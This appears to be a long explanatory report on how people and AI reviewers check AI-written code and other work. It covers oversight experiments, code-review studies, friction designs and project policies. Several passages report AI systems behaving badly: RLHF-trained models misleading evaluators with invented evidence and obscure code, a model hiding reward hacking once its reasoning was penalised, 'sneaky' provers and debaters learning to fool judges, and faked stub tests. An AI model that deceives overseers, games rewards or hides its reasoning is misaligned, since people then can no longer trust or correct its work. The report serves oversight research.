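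Here the difficulty of writing the code no longer kept the change out, and the maintainers' willingness to reject it did instead. They did not have to show that the code was faulty, and it may have worked. It is unclear whether AI made them more likely to reject it, because Reymont understood that the project had rejected a similar change in 2016, and a 13,000-line change written by a person could also have been too much to review. OCaml has not banned AI-written code altogether. In JF's forum thread *Rejecting AI-generated code*, another member describes its policy as fairly lenient and based on merit.

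*AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, a similar case from the Julia programming language, provides clearer evidence of poor work. The contributor admitted that he had forgotten to ask the AI at the end whether it had taken shortcuts or left any tests as stubs, which are placeholders that check nothing. The maintainer closed the pull request, describing it as 20,000 lines of unreviewed code with fake tests, and invited the contributor to return with smaller changes that he had read and understood. A reviewer who relied on a list of passing tests could have been badly misled.

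### Faults that got through

Unlike rejected work, outages show what happens when faults get past review. One interviewee in the study by Newman and colleagues described an AI-written change that fixed the original problem but broke the way people almost always view their mail. The team realised this only after merging it. The change looked successful to anyone who checked only the original problem, and finding the damage required knowledge of the rest of the product.

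Outages from AI-generated code also led the company in Chen and Stratton's interviews to require approval from a senior engineer, who is more likely to know the system. The company's earlier checks had evidently failed, but human-written changes cause outages too. Without comparing the outage rates of AI-generated and human-written code, we can't tell whether AI made outages more common or whether the new rule reduced them.

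The same failure occurred outside software in *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline. The lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and his filing cited court decisions that it had invented. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's 2023 decision penalising them, LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.

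The plaintiff's lawyers had relied on familiar prose and a colleague's reputation instead of making a check that would have taken minutes. The airline's lawyers made that check, could not find the decisions and told the court. Castel fined the plaintiff's two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Courts have found invented citations in many filings since, but these cases can't be used to estimate how often lawyers miss them, because a false citation is discovered only when somebody looks it up. Most code reviewers have no equivalent of an opposing lawyer, who has a strong reason to look for mistakes.

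## Experiments in scalable oversight and AI review

Research on scalable oversight tries to help people judge AI work, usually by having a second AI system look for mistakes or by making the work easier to check, much as the airline's lawyers helped the court in *Mata v. Avianca*. Developers also train AI systems on people's approval, so the kinds of fault that reviewers overlook can become more common in the next model, in addition to getting merged into the current work.

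### When approval is the reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of a model's outputs. Developers train a separate "reward model" to predict those judgments, then adjust the original model so that its outputs earn higher predicted scores. A model can earn the same increase in reward by making fewer mistakes (a lower w in the formula for the acceptance rate) or by making mistakes that people are more likely to accept (a higher m).

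Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to tell the two apart. They used tasks whose right answers they knew, which were two-choice questions about long stories and programming problems with about 34 tests each. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one that predicted how people judge answers to such questions and one that predicted which chatbot replies people prefer in general. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

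People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 people who evaluated answers had three minutes for each. The ten students who evaluated programs had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
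| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The last column covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of mistakes cannot explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

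The evaluators had not become lazier. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the model's work after it was trained (558 seconds, against 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators made more errors on the trained model's work, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

On the questions, the trained model misled people with more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more believable invented evidence, much as proponents of the claim about review friction would expect. But its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Students who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator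 wrote. Training for approval can therefore make a model's work more polished or harder to understand, depending on what gets past the people judging it.

### Flaws in the experiment

Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story, which was not enough to determine the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions. On those questions, it could do little to increase its reward except argue more persuasively.

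Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. That pattern was also absent when they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, although accuracy then stayed near chance. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it may not fully explain why the original model became misleading.

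They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, but they found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited each program to 384 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The limit may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators do not have time to check a long text. A hurried reviewer may not have that time but can still look up one passage, which these reward models could not do.

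The human results still show how badly people can judge work from a model trained with a reward that could not measure correctness. They are much weaker evidence of how often developers train models that way. In a further test by Wen and colleagues, models rewarded for actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less, so a better reward seems to reduce the problem.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preferences in the training data can lead to a related fault, in which a model agrees with users uncritically.

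### Training a model's written reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, so overseers can check that reasoning as well as the finished work for signs of reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns a reward through a shortcut the developers did not intend, such as making a test pass without fixing the fault. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger OpenAI model during coding tasks. They found that this could catch far more reward hacking than watching the model's actions and outputs alone, but warned that training might teach models to hide what they were doing.

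Google has since described an accidental example. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

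Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the signs in the solutions are an accurate measure, it took 126 by the end, about 46 of them silently. The number it disclosed would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was mostly solved.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in disclosure. It is weaker evidence that the penalty increased hacking, since models can find more shortcuts as training goes on anyway. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Anyone who supervises AI by reading its explanations faces the same danger that reviewers already face with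 pull request descriptions, which can improve without the work improving.

### Critiques written by AI

A reviewer who is told where a fault might be has less to search. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained a model to point out flaws in answers and showed its critiques to people evaluating those answers. With this help, the evaluators gave the answers lower ratings and reported more flaws of every kind, including serious ones, though most of the additional flaws were minor. Each evaluation took about as long as without the critiques, apart from the time spent writing down more flaws.

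Most of the flaws that assisted evaluators reported came from the model's critiques, and the evaluators edited only 15.3% of these before using them. About as many flaws came from the model as unassisted evaluators found in total, so assisted evaluators found fewer on their own than unassisted ones did. They may have had no need to find what the model had already pointed out, but the critiques did replace some of their searching.

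*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and then ranked critiques of the altered programs. Each critique quoted lines of code and explained what might be wrong with them. The researchers asked separately whether a critique was comprehensive and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, because a critique can identify a serious bug and also contain a false claim.

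*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that these critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist. A false report can take a long time to disprove, as the curl maintainers learned. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so a better critic will not necessarily keep up with the work it has to check.

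Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps, using a weaker AI model as the judge in place of a person. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed. The judge decided whether the solution was right. Hearing from a critic, rather than only from the model that wrote the solution, helped in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones.

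The critic had no reliable effect in the other two pairings, where it was about as good as the judge at recognising a wrong solution and so had little to add. The judges also became much less likely to check the solution themselves once a critic had commented, and they summarised its disagreement instead of testing it. This resembles automation complacency in people, although the judges were AI systems.

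The explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, and the three that benefited also used the most capable models. Software could verify the answers to these tasks, whereas a critic would be most useful where no such test exists. Still, the results suggest that a critique gives little protection if the judge accepts it without checking. They also suggest that a team could keep the process short, since one critique produced nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

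Critiques can restore part of a reviewer's understanding if they give the reviewer something to check. For example, a comment that a function fails on an empty list directs the reviewer to a particular line and gives them an input to try. A reviewer who tries it will understand that fault but may still know little about the rest of the change.

### Debate between models

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each has a reason to expose flaws in the other's argument, so the judge should not have to find them alone. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one system argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is much like a judge in consultancy. The same is true of a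 reviewer who has an agent's change and the agent's description of it, but nobody arguing against the change.

In early experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, but it helped less, or not at all, when the judge could see everything. Code reviewers can see the code, but if they do not have time to read most of it, a debater who quotes the important lines might still help them.

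Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. About half of them started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

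The accuracy of judges who read a debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs, but judges who read one were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. If the debates had improved people's understanding of the subject, this group should have done better on the related question too. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which Carro and colleagues describe as a benefit that carries over, but the increase was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore does not show whether debate restores understanding or mainly helps people choose the right side in the debate they have just read.

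The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments had no stake in the result and saw one debate each. People who judged debates all day might tire of them or start to trust one style of argument. AI judges would not tire, but debate did not reliably help them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

Training models through debate still rewards them for winning a judge's approval. Carro and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking after debate training than after training on ordinary AI feedback. Debate may therefore reduce the incentive to look right without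 being right, but it does not remove it.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters can choose and frame true evidence in ways that influence how the judge interprets it and what the judge decides later. A reviewer could correctly approve a change after a debate but come away with a mistaken idea of how the system works, which would matter when reviewing the next change.

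In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify, rather than competing to persuade the judge. For code, they might reduce an argument about a whole design to whether two requests can change the same record at once, which a reviewer could test. That would help the reviewer understand the disputed point, but the reviewer would still depend on the models to have found the right one, and the models wouldn't disagree about a fault they had both overlooked.

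### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Another approach is to train the model to produce work that is easier to check in the first place. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model, the "prover", together with a small one, the "verifier", on problems with known answers. The training repeated the following steps:

1. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
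2. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept.
3. A "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect solutions that the verifier would also accept.

The sneaky solutions exposed weaknesses that the verifier could learn to correct in the next round. The helpful prover had to write solutions that a less capable reader could follow. As training went on, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

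Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as its training went on, although only the small verifier had checked solutions during training. Of these methods, this one comes closest to restoring a person's own understanding, because the person reads the solution itself without needing another model's opinion of it.

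But people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Training to fool a small model had also made the prover better at fooling people, much as Wen and colleagues reported for training on a proxy for human approval. Readers cannot tell from a solution's clarity whether the helpful or the sneaky prover wrote it, so the method helps only if developers can make sure the model they release behaves like the helpful one.

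Writing for a weak reader can also make a model less accurate, an effect researchers call the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this by dividing the work between a solver model and a translator. The solver works out the problem in whatever way works best, and the translator turns the solution into a form that the verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. Ideally, the verifier would accept every translation of a correct answer and reject any argument for an incorrect one.

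For code, a translator might explain in plain language why a complicated function is correct. Checking that explanation would protect against some faults, but it would do less to reduce comprehension debt, because the reviewer might not learn how the code works or how to change it safely.

All of this assumes that people carry out the checks properly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore separates how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If these rates were, hypothetically, 10% and 5%, a false claim would survive one check at most 15% of the time. Three independent checks would reduce that to about 0.3%. But if the person made the same mistake each time, or the checks shared a weakness, the risk could stay at 15%.

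### AI reviewers and plausible but wrong patches

Software teams already use AI reviewers, often without a debate or a specially trained writer. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested how well such reviewers catch changes that are plausible but wrong. They collected 90 patches, or proposed fixes, that various coding agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 passed a standard benchmark's original tests, but under stronger tests, with some corrections by the researchers, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct.

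Three versions of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 reviewed every patch. From largest to smallest, they were Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Each worked at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the problem description and the code and run tests, but they had no internet access.

The share of accepted patches that are correct depends on how many wrong ones arrive. In published results for Django, the stronger tests reject 16.7% of the patches that pass the original ones. Out of 1,000 such patches, 167 would be wrong and 833 correct. Opus at high effort accepted 45.5% of wrong patches and rejected 5.7% of correct ones, so it would accept about 76 wrong and 785 correct. Of those 861 accepted patches, 91.2% would be correct, compared with 83.3% with no reviewer at all. The same calculation gives the last column of the table:

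| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Correct share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% | 87.5% |
| Opus, medium | 47% | 6% | 90.9% |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% | 91.2% |
| Sonnet, low | 65% | 6% | 87.8% |
| Sonnet, medium | 60% | 9% | 88.4% |
| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% | 90.3% |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% | 85.7% |
| Haiku, medium | 64% | 20% | 86.2% |
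| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% | 89.7% |

More effort improved the reviews, though for Opus nearly all of the improvement came between low and medium effort. At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without any recorded reasoning, which looks like rubber-stamping, and six of them were wrong. Reviews cost about 12 cents each for Opus at high effort and less than one cent for Haiku.

A human reviewer's false acceptance rate might change if wrong patches became rarer. This is less of a concern for the AI reviewer, which started each review afresh and so could not get used to seeing sound patches. But the calculation assumes that the sample represents the patches teams receive, and Django is only one project.

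Adding an AI reviewer is worthwhile mainly if people keep reading the work. In the review-time model, a person who spends 15 minutes on each of the 1,000 patches lets about 79 wrong ones through. If Opus at high effort screens the patches first, the person has about 17 minutes for each remaining patch and lets about 32 wrong ones through. If the person stops reading because an AI reviewer has approved the work, about 76 get through, almost as many as when the person reviews alone. These figures assume that the wrong patches Opus misses are no harder for a person to catch, which may be too optimistic. They also leave out the prevalence effect, which could make people miss more of the remaining faults.

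### Were the wrong patches really wrong?

The 45% figure may exaggerate how badly the reviewers did. A stronger test can require something the original problem description never asked for, so a reviewer could reasonably approve a patch that fails it. Opus classified the 55 wrong patches after the experiment and judged that 32 had failed a test of this kind. It judged that the description clearly required the tested behaviour for only six, and that 14 were unclear. The remaining three had not failed a test, and the researchers had found their faults by reading.

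Without the 32 disputed patches, 23 wrong ones remain, and Opus at high effort accepted 8 of them, or 35%. If all 32 were acceptable, and such patches were equally common in ordinary work, about 93% of patches would be acceptable before review and 97% afterwards. With so few patches left, the experiment no longer shows a reliable benefit from high effort for any model. The classification is also uncertain, because no person checked it and the model that made it was one of the reviewers under test.

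Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product that has an AI system review code before it goes into a project, and Zhang also works on it. The main result is unfavorable to such products. The team registered its plan for the Opus tests in advance but chose the Sonnet and Haiku tests after seeing the data. It also corrected 11 of the 90 labels after the reviews, though its conclusions about effort were the same with the original labels.

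The experiment shows that an AI reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a plausible patch is correct, at least as judged by the stronger tests. It had no human reviewers, so it cannot show whether people would have caught more incorrect patches.

### Errors that writer and reviewer share

A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 13 of the same patches, but they missed 21 of the same ones. Adding Haiku's review to Opus's would therefore have caught only five more wrong patches. Running the same model again may add even less, because Opus reached the same verdict both times on all 20 patches it reviewed twice.

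Some patches are harder to review, so any two reviewers, including two people, will miss some of the same ones. The disputed tests also add to the overlap, since both models may have been right to accept some of the patches counted as misses. But models from the same company may also share weaknesses because of similar training.

Memory is one possible source of shared errors. From the description alone, Opus could reproduce every new line of the official fix for more than half of the problems. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for problems whose fixes it remembered fully, compared with 27% for those it remembered in part. Opus may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it knew. An agent that had learned the same fix could write a similar patch, and the two systems would then seem to confirm each other. Shen and colleagues did not test this, and the problems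 whose fixes Opus remembered may also have been harder to review.

The patches came from many agents, so the experiment does not show how well a system reviews its own work. That matters because, in the projects that Zhong, Noei and colleagues studied, when AI reviewed agent-written code, the same system had nearly always written it. Shen and colleagues cite 2024 research in which language models acting as judges favoured their own outputs.

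More varied reviewers may help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels of AI judges discussed each case before deciding. When the judges were similar, a minority with the right answer switched more often than a minority with the wrong answer, even when the correct judges had been more confident. When the judges were varied, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often. But no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, so adding models does not guarantee an independent check.

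A person can get more from an AI review by reading the comments as well as the verdict. Across all settings, the reviewers approved wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the comments described the fault that made the patch wrong. Opus at high effort rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches, but its reviews described the relevant fault in 36 of them. Someone who read only the verdicts would have missed 14 faults that Opus described in reviews it marked "pass". Reading every comment also takes time, and some of the concerns will turn out not to matter.

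Reviews that rejected a patch were even more useful, because 216 of the 232 included a way to reproduce the problem, such as an input and its result. A person can run that example and understand the fault without trusting the reviewer. An approval comes with no such example, so relying on it means trusting that the AI reviewer looked in the right places.

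## Trials of added friction and machine checks

Teams that rely on an AI reviewer's approval are still trusting a second model. They can avoid this by deliberately adding back some effort, so that people have to think before accepting AI work. They can also use automated checks that don't require anyone to read the whole change.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think for themselves before they can accept an answer. Medicine and aviation used such steps first, for example as checklists. In *To Trust or to Think*, the 2021 experiment on reducing the carbohydrates in meals, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forcing functions and analysed the choices of 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and picked one ingredient to remove and another to replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the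 meals.

In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. In the forcing designs, they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
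| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but people without AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Across all meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% with forcing. That gap is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, forcing made people reject some good advice along with the bad.

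On these figures, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. If the AI was right 95% of the time, people would lose about five correct answers for each one they gained. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true of a change to a payment system, but probably not of a change to a help page.

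People disliked the forcing designs less than later accounts suggest. They rated these designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but wanted to use them frequently only slightly less, and that difference could be due to chance. The dislike was clearer among people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy demanding mental work.

Those same people seemed to benefit most. With forcing, the share of wrong suggestions they followed fell from 77% to 57%. Among everyone else it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. But both groups got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 and 17 percentage points respectively, so the difference in benefit may be modest.

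Forcing methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three of them failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking its answer took less effort than solving the problem. Making AI answers easier to check may therefore help more than making people pause.

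The question people have to answer also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people judge an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before their final judgement, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to work out what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

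Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not make the task more demanding. Asking both assumption and "what if" questions was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions helped them more, so a company that chose prompts by asking staff which ones were useful could pick the less effective kind. Coding agents also present plans for approval, but participants in this experiment did not judge code.

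### Highlighting possible errors

Researchers from MIT and the consulting company Accenture tested a gentler kind of friction on people doing work close to their normal jobs (*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, MIT Sloan Management Review). The participants were Accenture research staff, 140 of them according to Chakraborty (2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). They wrote two summaries of company profiles and could use as much of a ChatGPT text as they liked.

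One group saw the text without highlights. Another saw possible errors highlighted in orange and omissions listed in blue. The third group also saw purple highlights on passages that matched the prompt or known sources and so were probably correct.

| | No highlights | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and probably correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time | n/a | Not significant | 43% and 61% on the two tasks |

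The group without highlights also missed more errors than the others, 31% more on the first task and 10% more on the second. Marking text that was probably correct took people's time but didn't help them find more omissions.

The researchers call the highlights "speed bumps", but the orange highlighting also shows readers where to look. The gains may have come from these hints rather than from slowing down, as with the AI-written critiques. The tool was also hypothetical, and people had supplied some of the highlighting. The researchers left some planted errors unhighlighted, but MIT Sloan Management Review gives no separate figures for how many of these errors readers caught. Those figures would show whether highlights make readers more careful in general or only direct them to the marked passages.

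Participants in all three groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Renée Gosline, one of the researchers, takes this as a sign of overconfidence (quoted in Stackpole, *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*). It could also mean that people used the highlights without learning from them.

### Adding friction selectively

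If friction takes time and sometimes makes people reject good work, it makes sense to add it only where it is most likely to help. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tested this with 100 people answering multiple-choice questions on four subjects. In one group, anyone who had outscored the AI on a subject in a short quiz had to click a second time to see its answers on that subject. A message reminded them of both scores.

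Participants asked for the AI's answers less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They also asked less often about biology, where no second click was required, perhaps because they assumed that an AI that was weak at maths would be weak at biology too. Friction aimed at one kind of work can therefore change how people treat another. The experiment did not measure whether people noticed when the AI's help was wrong.

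*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that before accepting a high-impact code change, a reviewer might have to give a reason tied to evidence, or name the failure they expect before seeing the test results. It also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text. That would be habituation again, and a short experiment could easily miss it. In *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, La Rosa and Beretta say that most tests of friction have involved one person using one AI system under controlled conditions, and they doubt that the results carry over directly to whole organisations.

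### Rules for contributors

Open-source projects have started writing their own rules on AI contributions. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 of these policies. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI-assisted code, and 14.9% banned it. Two-thirds required a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the code. Nearly half (48.8%) required people to disclose their use of AI, and 43.4% held the human contributor accountable for the work. Some projects also limit how many pull requests a person can submit.

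These rules are new. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted to AI policy. Projects created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half of the 92. The study records what the policies require but doesn't measure whether they reduce faults, so the case for each rule depends on other evidence.

Disclosure has the weakest support as a way to catch faults. In most of the label experiments, telling reviewers that code came from AI had little effect on their decisions, and people who reported vulnerabilities to curl soon stopped admitting they had used AI. Disclosure rules can also be vague. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found projects that asked for disclosure when AI had written a "significant" portion of the code, or when someone had used it "meaningfully". Disclosure can still help a project decide whom to question.

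Asking authors to explain their changes has a better rationale, because it is hard to explain a change without understanding it or asking an agent for help. *Vibe Coding* describes an Anthropic trial in which the participants who retained their understanding had asked the AI follow-up questions and requested explanations instead of delegating everything. They chose to work that way, so they may have been more careful people to begin with. Claude Code now has a "Learning" mode that leaves small pieces of code for the programmer to write, which adds friction for the author before review.

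The advice to keep changes small is older than coding agents. Houck considers the research on this unambiguous, but the studies of project records and of reviewers' memory support smaller changes only indirectly, because they did not test a rule that limits size. People could satisfy such a rule by splitting one large change into ten, which would leave just as much code to read and might hide how the parts fit together.

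Companies often reserve extra approval for risky work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), half of 203 developers reported requiring additional human review for high-risk changes. For 90 days, Amazon required two people to review changes to about 335 critical systems, according to *Vibe Coding*. Neither example shows how many faults the extra review prevents.

### Human review for riskier changes at Meta

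Meta has published outcomes for a system that decides which changes people need to review. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that lines of code per human-submitted change rose 106% in a year and changes per developer rose 51%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Their system, RADAR, first excludes certain kinds of change, such as those to code covered by financial reporting law. A statistical model then scores each remaining change by how likely it is to cause an incident, and an AI reviewer looks for signs of risk. A change that fails any stage goes to a person. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes can pass the risk score, while the limit for some trusted automated sources is the safest 50%. An automated source that causes an incident can lose its eligibility.

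RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Compared with other changes, RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents one-fiftieth as often, and engineers reversed them a third as often. The paper reports that the median time to close a change was "over 330%" lower, which is impossible. Houck reads this as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%.

RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause incidents, so its low incident rate doesn't show that it reviews better than people. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags the riskiest 10% of changes, which include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would cause the remaining 40% of incidents, so even with no review, each would be about one-fourteenth as likely to cause an incident as a flagged change. RADAR's limits are usually much stricter than in this example.

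Meta also loosened the limit for some changes from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. The paper treats the low incident rate as a sign that this was safe, but it combines all RADAR-reviewed changes and does not separate the rates before and after. An awkwardly worded footnote seems to mean that experts examined the incidents and thought a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If so, that is more relevant than the incident rate to whether skipping human review did harm, although it depends on the company's own judgement in hindsight.

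In the review-time model, a reviewer who has 300 minutes for twenty changes and spends 15 minutes on each misses about 1.9 of the four faults. If a risk score instead lets half of the changes skip review, the reviewer can spend 30 minutes on each of the others. About 1.3 faults then get through if one-eighth of the faults are in the unread half. This kind of sorting lets fewer faults through than reading everything as long as the unread half contains less than about 32% of them. A team could estimate that share by having people review a random sample of the changes that would normally skip review.

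### What tests and staged releases guarantee

When people read less, more depends on automatic checks. A single passing test covers only one input, but many tests on random inputs can support a broader conclusion. If a program passes 300 of them, its failure rate on such inputs is probably below 1%, because a program that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. But real users may enter different kinds of input, and an attacker will look for inputs the tests missed.

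In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users first and watches for trouble. If something goes wrong, engineers roll back to the old version. This limits how many people a fault affects but doesn't prevent the fault.

Suppose a fault breaks one session in 10,000 on a service with a million sessions a day. If the company releases the new version to 1% of users for a day, the fault will break one session on average instead of 100. There is also a 37% chance that the fault breaks no sessions, in which case the company will go ahead with the full release.

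Engineers also have to recognise a failure when it happens. The Android snippet that accepted every security certificate would have passed through a staged release because the connections worked. Rolling back the app would protect later connections, but not passwords that an attacker had already read.

### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof can cover every possible input. Someone writes a specification, which states exactly what a program should do, and then a proof that the program does it, in a language a computer can check. A proof checker verifies that each step follows from earlier ones. The check doesn't depend on how careful the author was or how well the proof reads.

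AI systems can now write such proofs on a very large scale. In autumn 2026, Axiom Math announced an AI-written, computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof fills more than 10,000 pages. Anthropic published the same kind of proof for Fermat's Last Theorem.

People can know that the checked statement is true without following either proof, but they still have to confirm that it is the statement they meant. This is fairly easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because it fits on one line: if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A reader has to check that the formal version includes conditions like "positive" and that its symbols have their usual meanings.

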